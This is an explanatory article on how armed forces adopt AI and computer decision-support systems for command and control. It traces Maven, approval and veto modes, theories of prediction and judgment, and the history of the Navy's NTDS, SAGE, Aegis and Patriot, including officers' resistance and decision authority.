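# Adoption of AI decision-support systems in military command and control

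## Command, control and decision support

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers data and uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend decisions that a person makes. Armed forces use such systems in command and control, which means deciding what a force should do, giving the orders and tracking the results. Commanders have used computers to help them make decisions since the 1950s. Since about 2020, armed forces have been adopting systems that use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. Two questions recur wherever a headquarters receives such software: why the force adopts it, changes it or does not use it, and whether the same officer still has the authority to approve an action.

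### One strike, from report to order

The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding, checking, approving, striking and assessing a target. Suppose an army corps, a formation of several divisions, is trying to cross a river. A drone camera picks up a vehicle under netting beside a farm. An analyst at corps headquarters compares the video with a radar track from the night before and concludes that the vehicle is a rocket launcher. A targeting officer adds it to the target list, and the staff check whether it can be struck. *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* (Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse, 2025) gives the usual conditions: the staff still know where the target is, the expected damage to civilians falls within limits, the legal approvals are in hand, and a suitable weapon with ammunition is free. The colonel in charge of the corps's artillery then approves the strike, the staff send a fire order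 to a battery, which fires, and the drone returns to check the result.

Command is the legal authority to decide and give orders, together with responsibility for the result. In this corps it belongs to the commanding general. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) ties command to an individual, never to a headquarters. The general can delegate authority to the colonel but not responsibility, so if the shells land on the farmhouse, the general answers for it to the next echelon, or level, up the chain of command.

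Control means the procedures and equipment a commander uses to direct and monitor what he or she has ordered. Here they are the map, the drone feed, the target list, the radio net and the damage report. Quinn and his co-authors, who work at US European Command, complain that the Pentagon's big modernisation projects have mostly improved control, and within control mostly the link from sensor to weapon. A strike has a handful of preconditions, whereas committing a reserve force or launching an amphibious landing can have hundreds, most of which depend on one another. The launcher is therefore an easy case, and software that handles it well may be of little help with the harder ones.

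The colonel's right to approve this strike is a decision authority, the right of a named post or person to decide on a given kind of action. This authority is limited, so the colonel might have to refer a strike on a launcher parked against a hospital to the general, and a strike on a launcher across an international border to a minister.

Mission command means stating the aim and leaving subordinates to choose how to reach it. For example, a general could tell a division to keep rockets off a bridge until nightfall and let the division decide how. The US Army traces the idea to nineteenth-century Prussia, where reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The Army's manual advises tighter control when many units must act in close sequence, as in an air assault, and looser control in a pursuit. It also lists trust, training and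 the rules of engagement among the factors a commander should weigh.

A headquarters can work very differently from the way its manual prescribes. As the Army prepared the 2019 edition, General Stephen Townsend said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" and that for some of them the practice differed a good deal from the principle, according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis. Control practice here means the habits by which a commander and staff actually share information, approve actions and supervise subordinates. For example, one colonel may watch every drone feed in person while another waits for the hourly summary. Two corps with the same manual and software may therefore use the software quite differently.

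### What the software does

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is the fullest recent description of these systems. It lists six functions, which the launcher strike can illustrate.

| Function | What the software does | In the launcher strike |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and links them in one store that it keeps up to date | Joins the drone video to the radar track |
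| Generate | Produces information suited to one user's role | Gives the colonel the launcher, its priority and the batteries within range |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | Lets the staff run the legal check and the ammunition check side by side |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow from a decision | Formats and sends the fire order once the colonel approves |
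| Share | Opens the store, or part of it, to other authorised users | Lets an allied headquarters see the launcher but not the secret source that confirmed it |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older systems | Passes the target to the artillery's own computers without retyping |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count a system as AI decision support only if it performs all six. This demanding standard reflects their use of Maven as a baseline, which they chose because they had the most direct access to it. A program that only picks vehicles out of drone video would not meet their standard, but it fits the wider definition at the start of this section because it informs a decision that a person makes.

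Software for any of the six functions can take over more or less of the colonel's work. A system that displays information shows the launcher and the nearby batteries on a map, and the colonel has to notice the launcher, judge its importance and pick a weapon. A system that ranks sorts the forty vehicles that the drones reported that morning. The colonel still chooses, but will probably start at the top of the list and may never look at the vehicle in thirty-fifth place. A system that recommends proposes a course of action, which is one complete option for the commander to choose or reject, such as striking the launcher now with a specific battery and type of ammunition. The colonel then checks an answer instead of composing one. A system that acts sends the order itself or, where engineers have connected it to a weapon, fires the weapon.

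One product can do several of these on the same screen. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's example of a corps artillery officer, the software reports threats, passes on their priority and suggests the units best placed to engage them. Once a person approves, Maven sends the fire order to the artillery. Knowing that a corps uses Maven therefore reveals little about which tasks its officers have stopped doing themselves.

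Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and they treat software that nominates targets separately from autonomous weapons. When software makes a recommendation, the danger is that an officer follows bad advice against the evidence (automation bias) or rejects good advice (algorithm aversion). A weapon that selects and engages targets on its own may leave no officer in a position to make either mistake.

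### Approval mode and veto mode

When a weapon can fire automatically, its control mode determines what happens if the operator does nothing. In approval mode, the weapon fires only after a person approves that engagement. In veto mode, it fires unless a person stops it, even if the operator is on the telephone, wounded or cut off by jamming. Since the 1980s, operators of the American air defence systems Aegis and Patriot have been able to set them to engage aircraft and missiles automatically. Maven's fire orders resemble approval mode, except that they go to a battery whose soldiers still have to load and fire.

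Veto mode resembles a practice in the US Army manual, which asks subordinates, where possible, to report what they intend and then go ahead unless the commander forbids it. Commanders accept this from people they have trained and whose judgment they know. A lieutenant who goes ahead has also looked at the situation, understands what the commander wants, and can stop if circumstances change. A machine in veto mode has only the criteria it was given beforehand, so more depends on the person holding the veto, who usually has less time to decide.

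### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), economist Avi Goldfarb and military technology scholar Jon Lindsay split a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. This division explains much of what software can and cannot take over. They use prediction in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from the information available, so it includes both recognising a launcher under netting and estimating when it will drive off. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome is worth, such as the value of a safe bridge against the risk to a family in a farmhouse.

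Machine learning makes prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise the demand for judgment, just as a fall in the price of a good raises demand for whatever people use with it. For example, a corps that used to find four launchers a day and now finds fifty has to make fifty decisions a day instead of four.

If a general can write a rule in advance that covers the cases, such as to strike any launcher more than a kilometre from a building, one judgment covers them all, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect decisions to concentrate at the top. If the cases differ too much for a rule, each prediction needs a fresh judgment, and decisions move down to whoever knows the local situation. On this account, the spread of AI does not by itself centralise or decentralise command, a question that shared data also raises.

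They also sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the judgment is easy to define. Logistics and administration have good data and clear goals, so they suit automation. Strategy and command have neither, so they stay with people. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require hard judgments, so people and machines have to work together. The risky combination is a clear goal with poor data. For example, a machine used to find launchers in blurred images will mistake some milk tankers for launchers.

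Prediction and judgment are harder to tell apart in a system's output than in theory. A ranked list that puts launchers above tanks reflects somebody's view of what matters, and the colonel who works down the list may not know whether that view came from the general, a staff officer or an engineer at the supplier. Goldfarb and Lindsay call it an open question, for any given AI, who makes the motivating judgments and when. This affects decision authority, because the right to approve gives an officer less control if someone else has chosen what comes up for approval.

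### Lindsay's argument about settled procedures

Goldfarb and Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that war may lack good data and clear judgment. Lindsay (2023) builds on this in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* and makes a claim about where military AI will succeed. He argues that commercial AI works because companies operate among shared standards, stable rules and enforceable agreements, which produce regular data and make it fairly clear what everyone wants. These institutions break down in war. The prospects for automating a military task are therefore better the more the armed force has institutionalised it, with fixed steps, standard forms and known approvers, and the less its surroundings change. He also predicts that forces that adopt AI will probably make their procedures more regular in order to use it.

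Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that favour machine learning, taken from a 2017 article by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include large sets of past examples, clear feedback on success, no need to explain the decision, and a phenomenon that does not change quickly. Wars are rare and each is different. Their goals shift and are disputed, and commanders have to justify their actions, sometimes before a court martial. Only tolerance of error looks easier to meet in war than in business, and a hostage rescue does not meet even that condition. Lindsay also notes the irony that if AI speeds up war, as its advocates promise, it undermines the slow change it depends on.

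He also revives an objection from 1985. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned that year from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles, because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. Fire-control software has to make assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and the enemy can change those weapons on the day of battle. Similarly, the launcher crew beside the farm can switch to a different kind of netting.

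Lindsay argues mostly from theory and history, and his list of conditions predates large language models. The condition that rules out long chains of reasoning on varied background knowledge describes the machine learning of 2017 better than it does current systems. The spread of Maven since 2023 does not refute him, because targeting at a corps headquarters, although it takes place in a war, is fairly bureaucratic work with lists, forms and named approvers, and may be just the sort of task he has in mind. Logistics is more awkward for his argument. He and Goldfarb both consider it promising, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that ammunition data sit in the spreadsheets of individual units and that the Army's standard supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, so a task can be thoroughly documented and still lack usable data. Stronger evidence against Lindsay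 would be a system that performs well over a long period in fluid operations without settled procedures, or a run of failures in routine, predictable work where the data were good.

### Buying, licensing, testing and adopting

Claims that an army "has" an AI system can mean at least four things: that it has bought the system, given people access to it, tested it or adopted it. The evidence for each is different. A contract or budget line shows a purchase, and a count of licences shows how many people may log in. A test leaves a date, a unit and sometimes an honest account of how it went. Adoption means regular use that changes how work is done, so establishing it requires evidence from the work itself, such as a report that staff no longer compile by hand, fire orders routinely sent through the system, posts that the unit has cut or created, or a rewritten procedure.

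Maven's testing, adoption, active use and wider licensing were reported at different dates. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting, which amounts to adoption by one corps for one task. In 2025 the head of the agency responsible for Maven announced that it had 20,000 active users. That figure is better evidence than licences because people were at least logging in, but it does not show what they used the system for. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport, had licences.

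Quinn and colleagues report that ten of eleven combatant commands had Maven by April 2025, but this is weak evidence of adoption. Their account of a decision support matrix, a table of if-then conditions that links enemy moves to the commander's choices, is stronger evidence because it shows a change in daily work. Staff at European Command had filled in the matrix by hand in PowerPoint, and ten months later the software was feeding it live data. Quinn and colleagues write that decisions have become faster, but they give no measurements, and they belong to the command whose reform they describe.

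### Why a force might adopt

One explanation is that forces adopt systems that suit the way they already exercise control. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco come close to saying this when they argue that a system has little chance unless it supports existing workflows and units can tailor it to their own. They also argue that the real benefit lies in new workflows and changed decision authorities. If both claims are right, the easiest systems to adopt are those that change the least, and a force may have to fit a system into its existing workflows before it can get much out of it.

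A force would count against this explanation if it adopted a system for daily use that conflicted with its habits, without first changing the software or the habits, or if it rejected a system that closely matched them. Evidence about control practice has to come from before the system arrived, because the explanation cannot be tested if a system's success is taken as proof that it suited the force.

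Another explanation is that forces adopt systems that leave decision authority with those who already hold it. The colonel may welcome a system that alerts him to the launcher sooner but resist one that lets a division strike without asking him. Officers of his rank often have a say in what a headquarters uses, so their resistance can be enough to stop a system. It would count against this explanation if commanders willingly accepted a system that moved approvals to another post or to a machine, or resisted one that left every approval where it was.

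Explanations based on habit and on authority often predict the same outcome, so most success stories are useless for choosing between them. Cases where the predictions differ are more useful. If a corps whose staff already share one screen received software that suited their routine but moved approval of strikes from corps to brigade, the habit explanation would predict acceptance and the authority explanation would predict resistance. The predictions would be reversed for a brigade that had always worked by voice radio and now had to type everything into a shared database, while the same colonel went on approving the same strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a real conflict of this second type, in which units are reluctant to open their data to others who might misread it or find mistakes. Such a unit would keep all its rights of approval but lose its accustomed control over what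 its superiors see.

Three rival explanations do not depend on habit or authority. The simplest is that forces adopt what works better. Evidence against it would be a force keeping a system that did no better than the old method in a fair trial, or dropping, for reasons unrelated to cost or reliability, one that did better. However, fair trials are scarce, and Lindsay points out that the complexity of AI makes it hard for most policymakers and outside observers to check its promoters' claims. Forces may have to rely on officers' belief that a system works, without proof.

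Wartime urgency is another possible cause of adoption. Forces under fire may accept tools and shortcuts that they would debate for years in peacetime. If so, adoption should speed up when fighting starts or seems imminent. Urgency is less likely to be the main cause if a force at peace adopts tools steadily, or if a force at war keeps refusing a tool it could have within weeks.

Orders or money from above may instead drive adoption. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, directed all parts of the department to comply with its data decrees and to keep catalogues of their data that others could use. Money can also encourage adoption from below. Lindsay argues that military services and contractors both have reasons to oversell AI and undervalue the human work behind it. He recalls Parnas's complaint that colleagues wanted to continue the missile defense project, which they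 knew could not succeed, because it might pay for some good research. This explanation accounts well for contracts and licences, which a senior official can order, but less well for use, because nobody in Washington can see whether officers use the software each day. It would be less convincing if units took up a system before any order or budget reached them, or if some headquarters came to depend on the software while others with the same orders and funds let their licences lapse.

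## How officers received the first command computers

The US Navy began planning the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) in 1955 and installed it on the first three warships in 1961. Each ship's computers tracked the aircraft around a fleet, ranked the dangerous ones and recommended a weapon against each. Naval officers therefore had to decide whether to take a computer's advice about targets some sixty years before Maven, and some announced that they would refuse it.

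### Grease pencils and jets

In the early 1950s a warship directed its air defence from the combat information centre, a darkened room where sailors plotted radar contacts by hand. David Boslaugh describes the routine in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, part of a first-hand history of the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) he wrote after retiring from the Navy. A sailor read the position of a blip off the radar scope and marked it on a lit plotting table. After several blips, someone worked out the aircraft's course and speed and pencilled them beside the track, along with a track number, the altitude if known, and whether the aircraft was friendly, hostile or unidentified. No ship could follow every aircraft in a large raid, so each took a wedge of the sky and read its tracks to the others over voice radio. Sailors copied these reports onto plexiglass in grease pencil,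 writing backwards so the officers on the other side could read them.

This had worked for most of the Second World War, though sometimes barely. John Connally, later Secretary of the Navy, was directing a task force's fighters during a mass kamikaze attack when the raid almost overwhelmed the plotting teams. He had to stop managing the whole defence and guide one pair of interceptors himself. The jets that followed flew almost twice as fast as wartime aircraft. Exercises in the early 1950s showed that the fleet could not cope with the massed jet and missile attacks expected from the Soviet Union, a finding so alarming that the Navy classified it Top Secret.

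Graf (1964) supports Boslaugh's account of the problem. In *Case Study of the Development of the Naval Tactical Data System*, prepared for the National Academy of Sciences, he wrote that grease pencils and voice reports could leave a plotting room "saturated and confusing". He also listed several failed remedies. The Navy bought a British analogue system, but it handled too few targets and became more complicated as its capacity grew. An American analogue system was too inaccurate to go into service. Researchers at the University of Illinois proposed digital computers, which at the time needed so many vacuum tubes that one "master ship" would have to do the calculations for all the ships. The Navy rejected this plan because the other ships could not manage on their own.

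Commander Irvin McNally, a radar specialist, proposed an alternative in 1955. He set it out in fifteen typewritten pages, according to Boslaugh's *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*. McNally thought that an enemy would concentrate its attacks on a master ship and that losing it would blind the whole task force. He wanted to use the recently invented transistor to make a computer small enough for every major warship from the guided missile frigate upwards. Commander Edward Svendsen, who had been in charge of building the Navy's codebreaking computers, joined him that summer, and by the autumn they had written the technical requirements for the system.

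### From blip to recommended weapon

When a jet appeared on a frigate's radar, a sailor using NTDS still had to spot the blip, select it on a console and send its position to the computer. After several such entries, the computer calculated the jet's course and speed and moved a symbol across the screen to match. The symbol's shape showed whether the crew had identified the jet as friendly or hostile. If the jet turned, the symbol continued straight until the sailor corrected it against the radar.

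McNally wanted each ship to handle 1,000 tracks, but the Navy later cut the figure to 250. The sailors' attention was a tighter limit. *The Impact of Computer-Based Decision Aids on Organization Structure* (Spector, Hayes and Crain, 1976), a study for the Office of Naval Research, reported that one operator could usually attend to only 20 or 30 tracks. In heavy fighting or hard exercises, operators could stay fully alert for about an hour and a half, and their errors could rise to an unacceptable level.

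The frigate's computer then sent the track by radio to the computers on the other ships, so a carrier could see the jet before its own radar found it. Nobody had to read out positions or write backwards on plexiglass. The ships divided the work of tracking among themselves, and all saw the same picture. Smaller ships without a computer could receive the tracks on a teletype printer and plot them by hand.

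The computer also ranked hostile and unidentified aircraft by how dangerous it estimated each one to be, which the Navy called threat evaluation. For weapon assignment, it recommended either a gun or missile system on a particular ship, or a particular fighter. If it recommended a fighter, it calculated the heading and altitude for the interception, and the officer controlling the fighter could try other approaches on the screen. Lines on every ship's display joined each target to its assigned weapon.

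Graf notes that the computer could evaluate threats and assign weapons only if somebody could state strict rules for doing so. A committee of university laboratories, contractors and Navy bureaus studied how to evaluate threats, so the screen put one bomber above another according to a ranking worked out ashore before the ship sailed. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that one judgment made in advance can cover many cases if the cases are alike. Air defence came close to meeting that condition, because a ship under attack had to stop every enemy aircraft that could prevent it from completing its mission. Detecting and identifying aircraft still took human judgment, and Spector and colleagues wrote in 1976 that nobody had yet managed to automate either.

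### The captains' objections

In 1962 several officers who were about to take command of new guided missile frigates visited the NTDS project office. Boslaugh recalls them saying that "no damned computer was going to tell them what to do" or fire their nuclear-tipped missiles. They said they would take their ships to sea with the system switched off.

The project officers replied that NTDS would assist a captain's judgment and would never fire a weapon on its own. This was true, and the designers had included that safeguard seven years before the frigate captains asked for it. McNally and Svendsen told Boslaugh in interviews decades later that they had meant the computer to take over the plotting team's repetitive work but not to operate the firing key. Graf's study, written much closer to the events, describes displays that present the situation to a person "for choice or decision". Graf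 adds that the 1955 specifications had not materially changed when the system went into service.

The reply also answered only half of the complaint. A captain who keeps the firing key may still object to a machine that decides which aircraft he should worry about first and which missile he should use. The project officers could not promise to remove those recommendations, because they were much of the reason for building the system.

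One ship had to run the radio link between the computers, a job called net control. McNally and Svendsen insisted that any equipped ship, whatever its size, should be able to take over this job. Some senior officers equated net control with command of the task force and were angry that the captain of a frigate might do it. But net control involved giving each of the other ships an address on the network, and it carried no authority to order an attack. The project kept the requirement.

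Other critics said the equipment was too complex for sailors to understand and maintain. Svendsen knew this was wrong, because he had seen sailors master the Navy's codebreaking computers and even suggest improvements to the circuits. He could not say so, because the codebreaking work was secret.

It is hard to establish how common the resistance was. Boslaugh writes of determined resistance by many senior officers, but the officers whom Spector and colleagues interviewed in 1976 remembered only occasional resistance from some commanders five to ten years earlier. Boslaugh could have heard the frigate captains himself, since Graf's chart of the project's staff lists him as a lieutenant who finished a three-year course at the Navy's postgraduate school in 1962. For the 1950s he relies on interviews and documents, including Graf's study, so the two men's agreement on dates and events is not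 independent confirmation. Graf interviewed the people who built the system, for a study of how the project used its engineers, so his work can't be used to check what captains thought. Whether a computer could make decisions was already under discussion before any captain had the system aboard. *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* (1961), a student paper from the Naval War College, devotes one of its two parts to the question.

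Captains' use of NTDS does not prove that anyone had persuaded them of its value. According to Boslaugh, a captain who refused to use the system would probably have lost his command at once and might have faced a court martial, though the project officers did not mention this to their visitors. Connally and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wanted the system in the fleet after five years of development instead of the usual thirteen. In 1959, two years before the tests ashore ended, the Navy signed contracts for the shipboard equipment and began work on a building for the programmers, although the sea trials might still have gone badly.

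### Consoles, crews and training

The Navy made changes to the Naval Tactical Data System for the people who would operate it. Boslaugh's *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System* describes how engineers at the Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego built full-size wooden copies of the equipment in 1957. Sailors who would later run the prototype helped them check the layout and work out procedures. The next year, another group of officers and sailors acted out the work of a combat information centre at the wooden consoles, and what they learned went into the specifications for the ships' equipment.

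According to Graf, tests with working computers ran from April 1959 to November 1961. The programs crashed often. Sometimes they ran out of control and the computer seemed to have taken over from the operators, which was roughly what the frigate captains feared. Pressing two buttons at once could stop everything, and the sailors called these faults "coffee break combinations" because they could rest while the programmers looked for the cause. It was far better for the system's reputation that these failures happened in San Diego than on a warship. The Navy's independent testing organisation sent its own people to work at the consoles before it was formally required to.

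One important change had more to do with money than with officers' acceptance. The prototype had seven types of console, and the military specialists wanted more. The manufacturer, Hughes Aircraft, warned that sharper displays would cost over $100,000 each but that longer production runs of fewer types would save money. Lieutenant Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh went to the test site, learned what every console did, and wrote specifications for three types that could do the work of all seven. One measured the height and size of a raid, one was for entering data, and one was for using it. Operators used a switch on each console to tell the computer which job they were doing.

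The Navy answered the complaint about maintenance by creating a new trade, the data system technician. It asked experienced sailors to transfer and picked the best of the many who volunteered. About 75 enlisted sailors and a similar number of officers went to San Diego, where they learned the system by helping to test it. Boslaugh considers the technicians one of the main reasons for the system's eventual success. The first class of Navy programmers, about twenty officers and chief petty officers, joined the contractor's team and corrected its mistaken ideas about how a ship fights.

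These measures helped the crews more than the captains. Crews trained for two to three weeks ashore and at least a month aboard, but as late as 1976 a commander might have had no formal training in NTDS. Spector and colleagues report that commanders by then generally preferred to work with the system, though officers they interviewed at the training centre had noticed that commanders who understood it less also used it less.

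NTDS also needed more people than manual plotting did, about fifteen on a typical ship. The Navy at first gave junior officers the job of identifying aircraft, expecting it to need experienced judgment. The officers soon grew bored, and enlisted sailors did the job well enough.

The independent testers tried NTDS at sea from October 1961 to April 1962 on the carrier *Oriskany* and the frigates *King* and *Mahan*, and all three ships kept it afterwards. The Navy began installing it on the other frigates in the class of *King* and *Mahan* in 1967 and planned to finish in 1975, according to *Legacy of NTDS* on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki. By 1976 about a third of the Navy's ships had NTDS. Its adoption also brought a new trade, new posts and a new daily routine.

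### Who could order fire

The best evidence on authority comes from Spector and colleagues, who interviewed four officers at the Navy's NTDS training centre in the summer of 1976 and had them check the write-up. The officers taught or had worked with the system, and they generally thought well of it.

A ship's captain was responsible for its weapons before and after NTDS. Under the manual system he delegated air defence to the tactical action officer, who ran the combat information centre. That officer dealt directly with the supervisor of the plotters and gave the orders himself. NTDS led to a new post below him, the ship weapon coordinator, usually held by a junior officer. The coordinator gave the orders for tracking and engaging aircraft, while the tactical action officer watched, discussed the orders, and approved or rejected them. A force weapon coordinator on the flagship ran air defence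 for the whole fleet.

Routine air defence decisions were therefore delegated to a junior officer rather than to the computer. This suited a habit that the four officers described as widespread among captains, of letting the lowest competent level decide and stepping in only to forbid something. Under the US Army's manual, subordinates are similarly expected to report what they intend to do and then go ahead. On a ship, the superior could stand a few feet away and look at the same display.

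The computer could equally have moved decisions up to the captain. Some ships had a console on the bridge for the captain, who could now see the whole picture without asking anyone. In ordinary conditions captains mostly left the coordinator alone. They used their own mode switch so rarely that the Navy was removing it from new versions of the system. When the ship seemed likely to have to fire, however, the captain might come down to the combat information centre, and he sometimes took over a console or another officer's job. The four officers thought this slowed the ship's reactions, because the captain had less practice than the people he displaced. They gave no timings, and they were defending their own trade.

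From 1970 NTDS offered three settings for evaluating threats and assigning weapons, and the tactical action officer chose between them.

| Setting | What the computer did | What the crew still did |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Put the tracks in order of threat | Assigned every weapon by hand and decided whether to fire |
| Recommend | Also proposed which targets to engage and the best available weapon for each | Judged the proposal and decided whether to fire |
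| Assign automatically | Took weapons off less threatening targets and assigned them to hostile missiles | Decided whether to fire |

The automatic setting assigned weapons without going through the officer in charge, and was meant to catch a missile that an inattentive operator had missed. Spector and colleagues state that NTDS did not fire weapons in any setting, so firing remained in approval mode as defined here, and only the assignment of weapons came close to veto mode. They nevertheless write that people kept "veto power" over the use of weapons. The Navy at some point moved the firing key to NTDS, according to a chapter title in Boslaugh's history, but in the account from 1976 a person still decided whether to fire. Aegis, the successor to NTDS, could engage automatically.

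The argument for automating more was speed. A ship without NTDS could take five or six minutes to engage a target, and in that time a jet flying at 600 miles an hour covers fifty or sixty miles. NTDS shortened this time and its automatic setting shortened it further, but officers still resisted using that setting. By 1976 they valued the system for tracking many aircraft quickly and accurately and for exchanging data with other ships, and the dispute had narrowed to whether it should assign weapons without human approval.

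This choice is better evidence of what officers wanted than their use of the system as a whole, because the tactical action officer picked the setting, while the Navy's leaders had imposed the system. Their reasons were mixed, though. The four officers blamed poor training. According to the study, the program was also to blame because nobody aboard could adjust its rules for ranking threats and assigning weapons to suit local conditions or a captain's way of fighting. Programmers ashore made the corrections, which could take a long time. An officer might therefore have left the automatic setting off to protect his authority, or because he thought it would pick the wrong weapon.

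Crews that relied on the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) against aircraft did not rely on it to track ships and submarines. NTDS had a console for this work, but its display was not precise enough, so crews kept using conventional methods and entered the results in the computer only as a record. The tracking did not involve any decision authority, so their choice shows how much accuracy mattered by itself.

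### The Johns Hopkins studies

R. M. Hanes and J. W. Gebhard of the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University directly studied whether commanders accept automated recommendations. A later bibliography lists their *Acceptance of standard operating procedures in tactical decisions* (1962), classified Confidential, and *Commander acceptance and use of automated command-control procedures* (1963), classified Secret and the third part of a series on tactical command decisions. Only these citations have been found, and they don't include the studies' design, participants or results, so they cannot show whether commanders accepted or rejected automated advice.

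The titles and dates show that the laboratory was studying acceptance by commanders in the same years that the first ships received NTDS, and that it looked at obedience to written procedures as well as automated ones. A captain who ignores a computer's recommendation may also ignore the manual, and a study that measured both could have distinguished such captains from those who ignored only the computer. The laboratory also had some connection to NTDS, since Graf lists it among the groups that helped to solve the system's technical problems.

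### SAGE and control from the ground

NTDS grew out of an attempt to extend an Air Force system to ships. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, defended North America against bombers. Radars sent their reports to a ground centre, where a large computer combined them into one picture. Officers at consoles assigned interceptors to targets, and the computer calculated the course for each interception and sent it to the aircraft. People in the centre still decided whether to commit an aircraft. In 1954 the Defense Department set up Project Lamplight, a study group of about a hundred people directed by SAGE's managers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of its tasks was to consider how the same ideas could work at sea.

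McNally was a member of that group and had toured the SAGE sites. According to Boslaugh, McNally complained after several months that the group had barely touched the naval problem, and its director invited him to write the paper that became the plan for NTDS. Jerrold Zacharias, a senior MIT scientist who had worked with the huge SAGE computers for years, read about the transistorised machines and remarked that either he or McNally must be wrong, but he endorsed the paper.

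Both services built computers out of necessity, because jets had become too fast for people to plot by hand. Necessity also explains most of the difference in design. A ground centre stays in place and can hold a computer the size of a building, but a fleet moves, its ships join and leave, and any of them may sink. McNally rejected a command ship for a practical reason unrelated to a captain's rights, which was that losing it would blind the others. Graf gives a similarly practical reason for the rejection of the University of Illinois plan, which lacked single-ship capability.

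Authority explains the captains' anger better than necessity does, because the fleet was in danger whether or not they liked computers. Air Force pilots had flown headings given by ground controllers since the Second World War, and in SAGE the officer who assigned the aircraft sat in the same centre as the computer. The machine changed how he worked out an interception but left him in charge of it. NTDS put a computer inside a ship whose captain answered personally for every missile. The frigate captains in Boslaugh's story complained about their own missiles, although NTDS could also steer suitably equipped fighters to their targets by data link. Automatic steering took little away from a captain, because fighters had long taken their directions from someone else.

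Control practice would predict much the same, since directing fighters from a radar room was both an old habit and a settled division of authority. The quarrel over net control helps to separate habit from authority as explanations. The data link changed the routine of every combat information centre by replacing voice reports between ships, but senior officers were angry that a mere frigate captain might hold a job that sounded like command of the task force. Their rank was not actually under threat, but their anger is easier to explain by concern for authority than by attachment to voice radio.

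This explanation rests on a few episodes, nearly all from the Navy's side. Boslaugh and Graf are reliable sources on why the Navy did not copy SAGE, but not on how Air Force officers felt about working in it. The claim that SAGE met less resistance is inferred from how it divided the work, and evidence that Air Force controllers refused its advice while keeping all their authority would count heavily against it.

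## Aegis and Patriot, which can engage automatically

Aegis is the air defence system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Each combines a radar, computers that track what the radar detects, and guided missiles. Each can also fire in veto mode, without waiting for a person's approval. Crews using the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) still decided whether to fire. The main argument for automatic fire, which removes that decision, is that some missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to make it.

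### How much time a crew has

A missile skimming the waves comes over the horizon roughly 30 kilometres from a ship. If the ship's radar picks it up there, the missile arrives in 100 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 33 seconds at 900 metres a second. The crew has less time than that to decide, because the ship also has to track the missile, launch an interceptor and wait for it to reach the missile.

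The table uses assumed round figures: 10 seconds for tracking and identification, 3 seconds for the launch, an average interceptor speed of 1,000 metres a second, and a minimum intercept distance of 5 kilometres from the ship.

| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile gets within 5 km of the ship | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Tracking and identification (assumed) | −10 | −10 |
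| Launch (assumed) | −3 | −3 |
| Interceptor's flight (assumed) | −5 | −5 |
| Left for a person to approve | 65 seconds | 10 seconds |

The second missile is three times as fast but leaves less than a sixth as much time for approval, because the other steps take just as long. If four of the fast missiles arrived together, an officer who approved each shot separately would have about two and a half seconds for each. A captain who wants time for a second shot might aim to hit the missile 15 kilometres out. He would then have 22 seconds to approve the first shot at the slower missile and no time to approve one at the faster missile.

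*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes a fictional attack on an Aegis destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain has set the system to ask an operator's permission before it fires. Supersonic missiles appear, and by the time the crew sound the alarm, they have less than five seconds left. Montgomery, a Navy commander, wrote the scene to argue for more trust in automation, so it illustrates how little time a crew could have but adds no evidence.

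A crew usually has minutes to respond to an aircraft, so the need for speed is a much stronger reason to fire automatically at missiles than at aircraft. But the crew has to know which of the two is approaching before it knows how much time it has.

### Settings for identifying and firing

A crew has to label a track as friendly, unknown or hostile before engaging it. One of the main clues is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a transmitter queries an aircraft by radio and a device on board replies with a code. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how Aegis and Patriot divide this work between people and computers and finds that their settings are much the same.

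| What the computer takes over | Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Manual identification | Manual identification | Label each track and decide whether to fire |
| Labelling tracks | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode | Decide whether to fire |
| Picking out threats | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Approve each engagement |
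| Firing | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Stop an engagement they think is wrong |

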